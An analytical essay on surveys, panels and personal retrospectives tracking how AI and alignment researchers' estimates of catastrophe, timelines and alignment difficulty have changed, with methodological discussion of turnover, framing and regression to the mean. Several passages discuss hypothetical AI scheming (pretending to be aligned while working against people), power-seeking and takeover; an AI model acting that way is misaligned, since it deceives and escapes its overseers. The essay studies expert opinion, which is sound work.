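The score of −0.14 was also very close to zero. It would take only about eight of the 59 people answering "less", with the rest answering "about the same", to produce it. The actual answers varied with timelines. Attendees who thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median attendee thought it 50% likely by 2033. A change in timelines could therefore move this score without anyone changing their view of how hard alignment is.

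### Asking about alignment difficulty directly

None of these probabilities measures how difficult alignment is. Two researchers may both have a P(doom) of 20%, one because they fear that nobody will find a way to align superhuman AI in time, and the other because they fear that a company in a hurry won't use the method once it is found. A discovery that made alignment easy would lower only the first researcher's estimate.

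Some of Bensinger's respondents separated these possibilities in their comments. One answered 26% to the question about too little research and 66% to the one about unintended behaviour, and gave three reasons for the difference: whoever builds the AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, an aligned system might be less capable and so lose out to competitors, or alignment might be impossible. The first two reasons depend on companies and governments rather than on the technical problem, so better regulation could lower this person's 66% without any progress on alignment.

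A more direct approach is to ask whether a particular technical problem will turn out to be serious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher repeats estimates from a talk at the start of 2024 about three ways in which a trained model might end up with the wrong goals. The estimated chance of a catastrophic problem was 5–10% from simply making text-predicting models larger, 10–15% from later training that accidentally favours a badly behaved character among the many a model can imitate, and 20–25% from training that rewards models for results on long tasks in the world. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic would be between 32% and 43%, but they probably aren't. Estimates like these have an advantage over P(doom) because researchers can later check whether long-task training, for instance, caused the problem in question.

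The closest thing to a poll on difficulty is an April 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom came through a post on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Asked on a five-point agreement scale whether current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before AGI, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree". Most doubted that the field was covering the full range of plausible approaches, and over 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

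AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, says fewer than one in ten alignment researchers think today's methods will solve alignment before AGI. It was still giving this figure in the present tense in 2026, although the survey took place in 2024. AE Studio has an interest in the result because it works on neglected approaches to alignment, but it published the anonymised answers for anyone to check.

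Even this statement doesn't isolate difficulty. Someone could disagree with it because alignment is extremely hard, because AGI will arrive too soon, or because too few people work on the problem. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so very short timelines were probably not the usual reason. Berg and colleagues also found that researchers were not pessimistic about making significant progress before AGI. The two answers are compatible, since someone can expect a lot of progress and still doubt that the problem will be solved in time. Reporting only one of them could make the same 125 people seem either hopeful or despairing.

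It is less clear how well these respondents represent alignment researchers. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, which in this survey meant someone with a current grant, and the figures in its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* imply that 93 qualified. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. The majority had therefore joined after about April 2022 and had at most a few months to form views as alignment researchers before ChatGPT was released. One reader, who had given up on the survey partway through, expected it to attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

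Interviews let people explain what they mean by difficulty. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions included what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how likely that was. The most common scenario was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. The other eight may not have discussed it, since not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer also chose people partly for their range of opinions, so these counts can't be used to estimate proportions in the field. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

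Alex Turner was one of the two who rejected the takeover story, and his reasons were about difficulty. He argued that language models had not turned out to be "literal genies" that twist every request. When he briefly described a small program, the model usually wrote what he had in mind, without his having to list many things to avoid. He still thought AI might take over on a person's instructions. Ben Cottier was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly and wanted to buy time to try many of them. Both spoke in roughly the same period about the same generation of models.

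Part of the disagreement was about how much anyone could learn from those models. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be not radically different from GPT-4, and four leaned towards something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that people had recently expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, and he thought they might be making the same mistake with language models. Someone who agrees with Filan has little reason to change their mind about how hard it will be to align ChatGPT's successors, even if ChatGPT follows instructions perfectly.

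Many interviewees didn't want to give a probability of catastrophe and complained that the question wasn't useful. Nora Belrose, however, put the probability of an AI takeover at around 1%. She gave around 5% to a future in which a few people permanently hold nearly all the wealth and power. Adding these would give her a P(doom) of about 6%, most of which doesn't depend on whether anyone can align AI. Like Bensinger's respondents, interviewees often understood the same question in slightly different ways, but here the interviewer could notice this during the conversation.

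Some researchers have since become more hopeful about the difficulty of alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the 17 interviewees, now thinks current strategies will be enough. Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. That condition makes his estimate more informative about difficulty than an ordinary P(doom), because the lower figure doesn't depend on better alignment research. It could still reflect a change in his view of politics. Nobody has asked the same researchers about the AE Studio statement again, so it is unclear how many of them would now agree with Dalrymple.

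### AI experts outside the field

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a different population. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of the 111 who responded (about 10%), two thirds were academics and only about 9% worked on AI safety.

These experts were divided about how serious the danger was. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), mean agreement that the risks are overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Mean agreement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly was 2.71, 2.93 and 1.29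 respectively.

Each average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that it is based on only seven people's answers. If one of the seven had switched from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing, the mean would have risen by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey. Field's results are therefore useful for describing academics and engineers, but provide almost no evidence about opinion among alignment researchers.

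About 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety. Field also had participants rate the statements before and after reading a short passage. Most of the passages were warnings about AI or other technologies, and participants' answers barely changed. This is one of the few times anyone has recorded the same experts' views twice, but a few minutes with a short text is a weak test of whether years of evidence can change someone's mind.

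The AE Studio survey and Field's survey asked different groups different questions, so their results would be expected to differ even without a sudden loss of concern. In 2024, most "alignment researchers" in the AE Studio survey doubted that the field was on track and wanted to slow AI down. In 2025, over 40% of the "AI experts" in Field's survey thought the risks were overstated.

### Which results can be compared

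Comparisons within one survey are the safest, because the same people answered at the same time. No two of these surveys used the same question with the same population, so no pair can measure a change in average opinion, let alone changes of view by individuals. The 2020 and 2021 surveys can still be compared on the spread of their answers, which was very wide in both. The table gives each source's main result and the comparison it best supports.

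| Date | Who answered | Question | Result | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | How each scenario ranks, if AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Medians of 10–12.5% for five scenarios, 20% for "other" | One scenario with another |
| August 2020 | The same 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | Median 10%, mean 23% | The same people's answers for the next 50 years |
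| May 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk (Bensinger) | A drastically worse future, from too little safety research or from AI not doing what people intended | Medians of 20% and 30% | The two questions with each other |
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 safety experts (*Big Picture AI Safety*) | How AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 7 accepted the takeover story to some degree, 2 rejected it | The reasons people gave, not the counts |
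| April 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers (Berg and colleagues) | Whether current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI | Most common answer "somewhat disagree" | The same people's answers about progress and timelines |
| Published 2025 | 111 AI experts, few of them in safety (Field) | Whether people overstate catastrophic risks | 43% agreed | Academics with people in industry |
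| February 2026 | 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% | Attendees with earlier and later timelines |

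## Repeated surveys and panels: changed averages and changed minds

None of the surveys of alignment researchers repeated an earlier one, so they can't establish even a trend. AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers nearly identical questions since 2016, and their answers do show a trend among AI experts more broadly. But a trend can result from people entering and leaving the field, even if no one changes their mind.

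### How turnover moves an average

Take a field with the same number of members at two dates. Some members stay, the others leave, and an equal number of newcomers take their places. The field's average opinion then changes by

s(S2 − S1) + (1 − s)(E − L),

where s is the share of members who stay, S1 and S2 are the stayers' averages at the first and second dates, L is the leavers' average at the first date, and E is the entrants' average at the second. The first half of the sum comes from people changing their minds, and the second half comes from turnover.

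Suppose 100 researchers have an average P(doom) of 40%. Forty of them stay, and their average is still 40% at the second date. Sixty leave, who also averaged 40%, and sixty people with an average of 15% join. The change is

0.4 × (40 − 40) + 0.6 × (15 − 40) = −15 points.

The average falls from 40% to 25%, and nobody has changed their mind.

The effects of stayers changing their minds and of new people entering can also cancel out. If the forty stayers' average had dropped from 40% to 25%, it would have lowered the overall average by six points. Sixty entrants with an average of 50% would have raised it by six. The poll would show no change, although the people who stayed had become much less worried.

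Alignment research has grown instead of keeping the same size, which makes newcomers matter even more. If all 400 people in the 2022 headcount had stayed in the field with an average of 40%, and the 700 who make up the difference by 2025 had averaged 15%, the new average would be about 24%. Nobody would have needed to leave. (The arithmetic is exact only for means. Most surveys report medians, which newcomers can also shift, but not by an amount that anyone can work out from group averages.)

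To split a measured change into its two halves, somebody has to know which people answered both times.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it wrote to the researchers it could reach who had recently published at certain leading AI venues. In the best-known question, respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, that is, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate, randomly chosen group estimates when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the first three waves.

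| Wave | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance, all tasks | Wait from the survey date | Year with a 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |

Each of these years comes from an average of all respondents' forecasts and is not a typical respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and take the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure for all tasks as 2059,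 and the later paper gives 2060.

Between 2016 and 2022 the date for all tasks hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the same result as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the wait fell from 45 years to 37. Both descriptions are correct. A researcher who answered "about 45 years from now" in both years would have moved their date six years later, while one who answered 2061 both times would have shortened their wait by six years. It is hard to say which of them kept the same view, so anyone measuring changes in timelines has to decide beforehand whether "no change" means the same date or the same wait.

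The next change was much larger. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both shifts were statistically significant when Grace and colleagues tested them on the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities.

Turnover probably can't explain such a large shift in so short a time. If newcomers had replaced half of the researchers between the two waves and the other half had kept their views, the newcomers would need to expect the milestone 26 years earlier than the people they replaced. If they had replaced only a fifth, the gap would need to be 65 years, much longer than the entire wait respondents predicted in 2022. This check is rough because the headline year isn't a simple mean, but it suggests that many AI researchers brought their timelines forward.

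In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 it also invited authors from three more conferences and a journal, which is the main reason the sample nearly quadrupled. If authors at the new venues had always expected AI sooner, adding them would have moved the average without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that authors from the new venues and the original two had similar opinions.

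The forecasts for particular abilities changed less. Of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, respondents expected 21 sooner in 2023 than in 2022 and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Eighteen of the tasks had also been in the 2016 survey, and for 15 of those the predicted date had since moved later. So the same population could shorten its forecasts for AI in general while pushing back its dates for many narrower tasks.

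AI Impacts has also published the 2024 wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the movement towards earlier dates apparently continued.

### Framing effects larger than the trend

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents see fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half see fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate how likely the milestone is within each. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups presumably held the same views. The 17-year difference between their answers is larger than the 13-year change between the waves.

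The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. The 2023 date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, and the gap was over sixty years in each of the first three waves. This is surprising because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the reason, but they mention that before the occupations question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

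The trend still holds despite these gaps. AI Impacts uses both versions in every wave, so a constant bias cancels out when waves are compared. In 2023, even the version that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined figure for 2022. The gaps matter more for claims about individuals. If the form of a question can double the wait that people report, a researcher who said 30 years once and 20 another time may just have answered two different versions of the question.

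Answers about risk have been much steadier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median was 5% again in 2022 and 2023. AI researchers could still have changed their minds about the danger, because a median stays the same when equal numbers of people cross it in each direction. Five per cent is also a popular round number, so a fair number of people could become somewhat more or less worried without moving the median.

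In a separate 2019 survey, machine learning researchers gave a median answer of 2% to a similar question. Across all these polls, the median fell by more than half after 2016 and returned by 2022, but differences in wording or sample are a more likely explanation than a change in worry. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the 2019 respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it then had, against 47% in 2016. Support for safety work was therefore higher in the poll with the lower figure for catastrophe, so neither number alone measures "concern about AI".

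All of these respondents are AI experts at large. In 2023 only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if every one of them had converted since 2022, the medians might have looked much the same. (Non-response is a separate problem, since 15% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 took part.)

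### The 2016 respondents, asked again

The 2019 survey is unusual because it included a small panel. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed both people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and researchers who had not, and published the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The full sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2016 forecast of 2061. Among people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076.

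The two cross-sections alone suggest that nothing changed. The panel suggests that the people who stayed may have come to expect AI later, and that others who expected it sooner made up the difference. The two halves of the formula would then have cancelled out. But the panel was small and the 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. The panel also ended before GPT-3, so it doesn't show how anyone reacted to large language models.

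### A panel of AI experts, asked every month

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, surveys the same AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, is on a par with the rise of humans. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, from which the institute could calculate that person's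 expected level. For example, someone who gave 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 9 had an expected level of 8.

The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the whole group, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised their answer and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

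These figures show the difference between gross change, which counts all movement in either direction, and net change, which is what remains after opposite moves cancel. About 40 people went up by more than a point and about 29 went down by that much, so roughly 69 people, or 26%, moved substantially. But only about 11 more people rose than fell, and the averages moved by a fraction of a point. A repeated cross-section would have recorded only the small rise in the average, so readers could not have told whether a quarter of the panel had moved a lot or everybody had moved a little.

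Silver's scale measures AI's importance, not whether its effects are good. A point is a large difference, like that between electricity and agriculture, but someone could go from 7 to 9 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases or because they now expect it to take over the world. The 26% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the AI experts converted. The small net change also does not show that they are stubborn.

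Counting only each matched expert's most likely level gives a different impression. The share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. But a small shift in probabilities can change an expert's most likely level. A person who gave 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8, then swapped the two numbers, would count as having changed their forecast, though their expected level would have risen by only 0.02.

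### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP also shows that a change in how researchers report an answer can easily look like a change in the answer. In the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would, after 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

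Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 95% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because people disagree about what they are looking at. Her expected share is

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%,

more than twice her probability. She could raise her answer a year later only because she had come to think her colleagues more excitable.

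Someone who worked on the LEAP report at first defended the probability wording, arguing that nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true, whereas the institute can score and reward forecasts of the panel's verdict. In December 2025 the institute changed the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording seems right because it matches what the experts answered.

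Critics also complained that the slow scenario was not slow. It includes household robots that can make coffee and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The author who had defended the probability wording replied, in a personal capacity, that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. A panel that uses this question would still miss some changes of mind, because an expert who went from expecting no progress to expecting the slow scenario would pick "slow" both times.

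The eighth wave's question is closer to an ordinary forecast. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. That is three years later than the 2047 of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet. The later date doesn't show that experts have lost confidence since 2023, because the respondents were different and LEAP's date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing by 2100 that AGI exists.

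### Drop-out, repeated asking and regression to the mean

Linking answers deals with turnover, but a panel's average can still shift because some members stop answering. Say a panel starts with 50 people whose P(doom) is 60% and 50 whose P(doom) is 20%, for an average of 40%. At the next wave, 45 people from the first group reply but only 25 from the second. The average of the replies is now about 46%, although again nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes this error, because all 70 differences are zero.

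But it can't recover the views of the 30 who left, who may have changed their minds the most. A researcher who decides that alignment is nearly solved and quits the field, as one of Transformer's interviewees did, is likely to ignore the next questionnaire. A panel of alignment researchers could therefore lose the people who most clearly changed their minds, which would make opinion look stable.

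Being a panellist can also change what people say. By its eighth wave, LEAP had sent its members questions about robotics, the economy, security and the automation of AI research. Some members will have read more about AI as a result, and may have changed their views because of things a colleague outside the panel would never have come across. Others may remember their last answer and repeat it to look consistent, which hides a real change. The usual remedy is to put the same questions to a fresh group at the same date and compare the answers. This should matter less in AI Impacts' survey, which goes to new authors and has run only four times. Inviting authors from six venues instead of two also lowered the share who might remember an earlier wave.

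Regression to the mean is easier to miss. Suppose a panel includes 90 researchers whose settled P(doom) is 30% and never changes. They aren't sure of the number, so each time someone asks, a third of them happen to answer 20%, a third 30% and a third 40%. Of the 30 who answered 40% the first time, about ten will answer 20% the next time, ten 30% and ten 40%, which averages 30%. They will seem ten points less worried. The 30 who first answered 20% will seem ten points more worried, and the average of all 90 will not have moved.

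Anyone who resurveys only the researchers with the most alarming forecasts in 2020 should therefore expect their average to fall, even if language models had never appeared. Resurveying everyone, whatever their first answer, avoids part of this problem. Asking people the same question twice within a week or two also helps, since hardly anyone's beliefs will have changed by then and the differences show how much their answers vary by chance. Chance variation probably also explains some of the 26% of LEAP panellists whose answers moved by more than a point. A third wave would help to separate these panellists from those who really changed their minds, who should tend to stay near their new answers.

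### No comparable panel for alignment researchers

Nobody outside AE Studio could turn its 2024 survey into a panel, because Berg and colleagues published the answers without names.

The closest thing to a recent series of polls comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. On 16 June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed with seven statements. One was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Another was that aligning AI to specific values is underrated compared with work on controlling it. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward posted a second set of fifteen statements six weeks later.

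At least fourteen of the fifteen July statements were new. The remaining one was also about aligning AI to specific values, but its explanatory note discusses whether this would make a loss of control more or less likely, not whether researchers underrate it. The series therefore has two dates but no question that clearly measures change between them. It could easily have included one, because some of the same people answered under their own names in both months. Before the July polls opened to the public, a panel of 14 researchers answered most of them privately, and at least four of the 14 (Michael Dickens, Dawn Drescher, Cameron Holmes and Tristan Katz) had commented on the June polls.

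The July results, in CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, also show how much an average depends on who answers. Respondents rated the statement that extra work on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, is more important than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, forum readers averaged −1.2 and the panel of researchers +1.2. CaML warns that its panel is probably more interested in s-risks and animals than most alignment researchers are. If CaML had polled the readers one month and the panel the next, the average would have risen by 2.4 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

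In the discussion under *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), one forum reader reports having moved an answer "quite a lot" during the July polls, after a comment made clear that the question meant something other than they had thought. In a panel that linked each person's answers, this would look just like a change of mind, which is a good reason to collect comments along with the numbers.

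A few forecasters do publish linked answers of their own, in which the same people answer the same question at different dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole human research staff. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who until then had the shortest timelines in the group, gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. But the group is tiny, and its members could have changed their timelines without changing their views on how hard alignment is.

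Philosophers have already tracked changes of view across their profession. In the PhilPapers surveys, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers the same questions about the main disputes in their subject in 2009 and 2020, and linked the answers of people who took part both times. Readers can therefore check, for each dispute, whether the people who answered twice moved in the same direction as the profession. This may be harder to do for alignment research, because a question about "aligning AI" might not keep its meaning over eleven years as well as a question about free will does. Alignment researchers could avoid this problem by describing a particular system and a particular failure instead of using the word "aligning". They could also start from old answers. Bensinger's two questions from May 2021 are still available, along with his respondents' comments on how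 they understood them, and he could ask them again of anyone whose earlier answer he can still match to a name.

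## Public retrospectives by alignment researchers

Nobody has run a panel of alignment researchers, so most of the evidence about how individual researchers changed their minds comes from essays they chose to write. A survey records a number at each date, but in an essay a researcher can also explain why the number changed, what happened first, and which beliefs changed together. If their timeline and P(doom) both changed, they can say whether one change caused the other, which a pair of survey answers can't show.

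### Two accounts from early 2024

Erik Jenner was about 18 months into a PhD on AI safety when he posted *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*. Lawrence Chan, who had started his PhD in the autumn of 2018, copied the idea in *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*.

In 2018 Chan held what he calls a MIRI worldview. He expected AGI to resemble AlphaGo, with an explicit search through possible futures, and to require many undiscovered "key insights" about intelligence. He also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. He had heard people at OpenAI argue that making models larger would be enough, but he didn't believe it until he saw GPT-2 in 2019. By 2024 he expected progress to be fairly gradual and thought human-level AI would probably arrive by 2035, whereas his median in 2018 had been between 2050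 and 2060.

Those changes have a common source. Chan writes that his belief in missing insights had both lengthened his timeline and made a fast takeoff seem more likely. When he gave up that belief, he lost a reason for each of the other two. Separate survey questions about timelines and takeoff would have recorded both changes but not the connection between them.

Chan's P(doom) fell "substantially", though he gives no figure. His timeline also shortened by about 20 years, which, other things being equal, should have made him more worried. He gives three reasons for the fall. The first is that far more people now work on the problem (he estimates about 20 full-time researchers in 2018 and between 300 and 1,000 in 2024). The second is that governments might manage to slow AI down. The third, and the only one about how difficult alignment is, is that he now thinks improvised, "unprincipled"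 alignment methods might keep working on powerful systems.

Chan is also less sure what P(doom) means. In 2018 he pictured either an AI that instantly defeats humanity or a utopia, but he now takes seriously many outcomes in between. Expecting a slower takeoff has made him think an instant defeat is less likely. But he thinks misuse is a bigger danger than he used to, partly because a slower takeoff gives people more time to misuse powerful systems.

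His opinion of research changed too. He had thought that getting machines to infer human values from human behaviour was one of the most important problems, but he now considers most of his own work on it "basically useless". He has become more interested in quick experiments and in interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a neural network. He used to think interpretability was probably impossible to achieve in time.

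Jenner's changes were smaller. He had become less worried that the first AI systems able to transform the economy would scheme, or pretend to be aligned while secretly working against people. He thought they were a bit less likely to try, and he credits Redwood Research with convincing him that they would struggle to succeed if developers were reasonably careful. But he was "not much more optimistic" overall, because other dangers had become more prominent in his mind. Companies might skip even simple precautions, or handle the early systems safely and then fail with more capable ones.

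This resembles the imaginary researcher whose P(doom) stayed at 30% while the reasons for it changed, but Jenner has a fairly ordinary explanation for the apparent coincidence. He hadn't previously judged the other dangers unlikely, but "wasn't thinking about them as much". Someone who has worried about one danger for years may start to notice others only when the first seems less urgent.

Jenner also ranks what changed his views, putting experience of doing research first, followed by reading, conversations with people in Berkeley, and thinking things through. He does not list new models, although he mentions that GPT-4 was about as impressive as he had expected. He quotes his own prediction from 18 months earlier, so readers can compare his old view with his new one. He wrote then that if things go well, researchers will at some point "basically have a plan for aligning AI" and only technical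 problems will remain. He now finds that a strange way to put it, and expects people to keep improving their methods just fast enough to stay ahead.

### Three researchers who became less worried

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) says he stopped believing arguments that had shaped his views, "undid those updates" and became more optimistic as a result. He stresses that he has no positive argument that alignment is easy.

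One idea Turner rejects is that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that such systems typically seek to maximise a reward signal, and will tend to seize control of the signal once they are intelligent enough. Turner replies that in modern methods the reward mostly determines how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. He argues that this process doesn't require the network to care about the reward. He says this mistake led him to spend thousands of hours proving theorems about why AI systems would seek power. The two papers from this work are a public record of what he was doing at the time.

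He also attacks the "counting argument" for scheming. According to this argument, an AI that is really trying to do its task needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, since it will behave well for strategic reasons. There would therefore be more possible schemers than non-schemers, and training would probably produce a schemer.

Turner replies that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about arithmetic. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these additions, and it learned to add. Counting functions would have predicted that the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, because a function that gets all 992 right could give any answer to the others, and almost all such functions would get most of them wrong. Training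 strongly favours some functions over others, so the number of functions of each kind is very little evidence of which kind will emerge.

Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that prominent supporters of the counting argument had never counted functions in this way. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had always meant something else, such as counting the settings of a network's parameters. The objection matters a good deal to whether Turner is right about scheming, but less to whether he changed his mind, since he could have been persuaded by a weak version of the argument and then noticed the weakness.

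Turner limited his claim to text-predicting models with a little further training and excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. His remaining fears included people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power among the systems' owners. We therefore can't infer from his optimism in 2024 what he would think of an agent trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

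In January 2026, David Dalrymple lowered his extinction estimate from 40–50% to 5–8%, the largest numerical change in any of these accounts. His estimated odds of extinction fell by a factor of 8 to 19, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared. He explained the history behind the change in two written conversations early in 2026, under his online name, davidad.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, Dalrymple recalls forum comments from 2012 in which he said AI risk didn't concern him because he thought minds were naturally drawn towards good values. He later retracted the comments. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 convinced him that a machine could become a dangerous strategist without acquiring any wisdom. Language models then brought him most of the way back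 to his original view. Someone who knew only his views in 2020 and 2026 would see a pessimist who became an optimist, and would miss his earlier optimism.

In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, models went from only imitating human values to understanding what goodness is. He still thinks a machine could be brilliant and amoral, and cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as proof. But he now believes the most efficient way to build a capable system involves having it learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes alignment much easier than he had thought.

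Dalrymple's confidence came back "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He admits that this should make some readers very suspicious, and that it would have alarmed him in 2024, when he was publicly advising people not to have such conversations. Alfour thinks the suspicion is justified because people draw answers from language models that reflect their own psychology, and long conversations then train their brains on a source that isn't anchored in reality. Dalrymple replies that he tests his explanations by comparing how different models, and different versions of one model, respond to the same context. Readers can't repeat most of those conversations, so this reason for changing his view is much harder to assess than Turner's.

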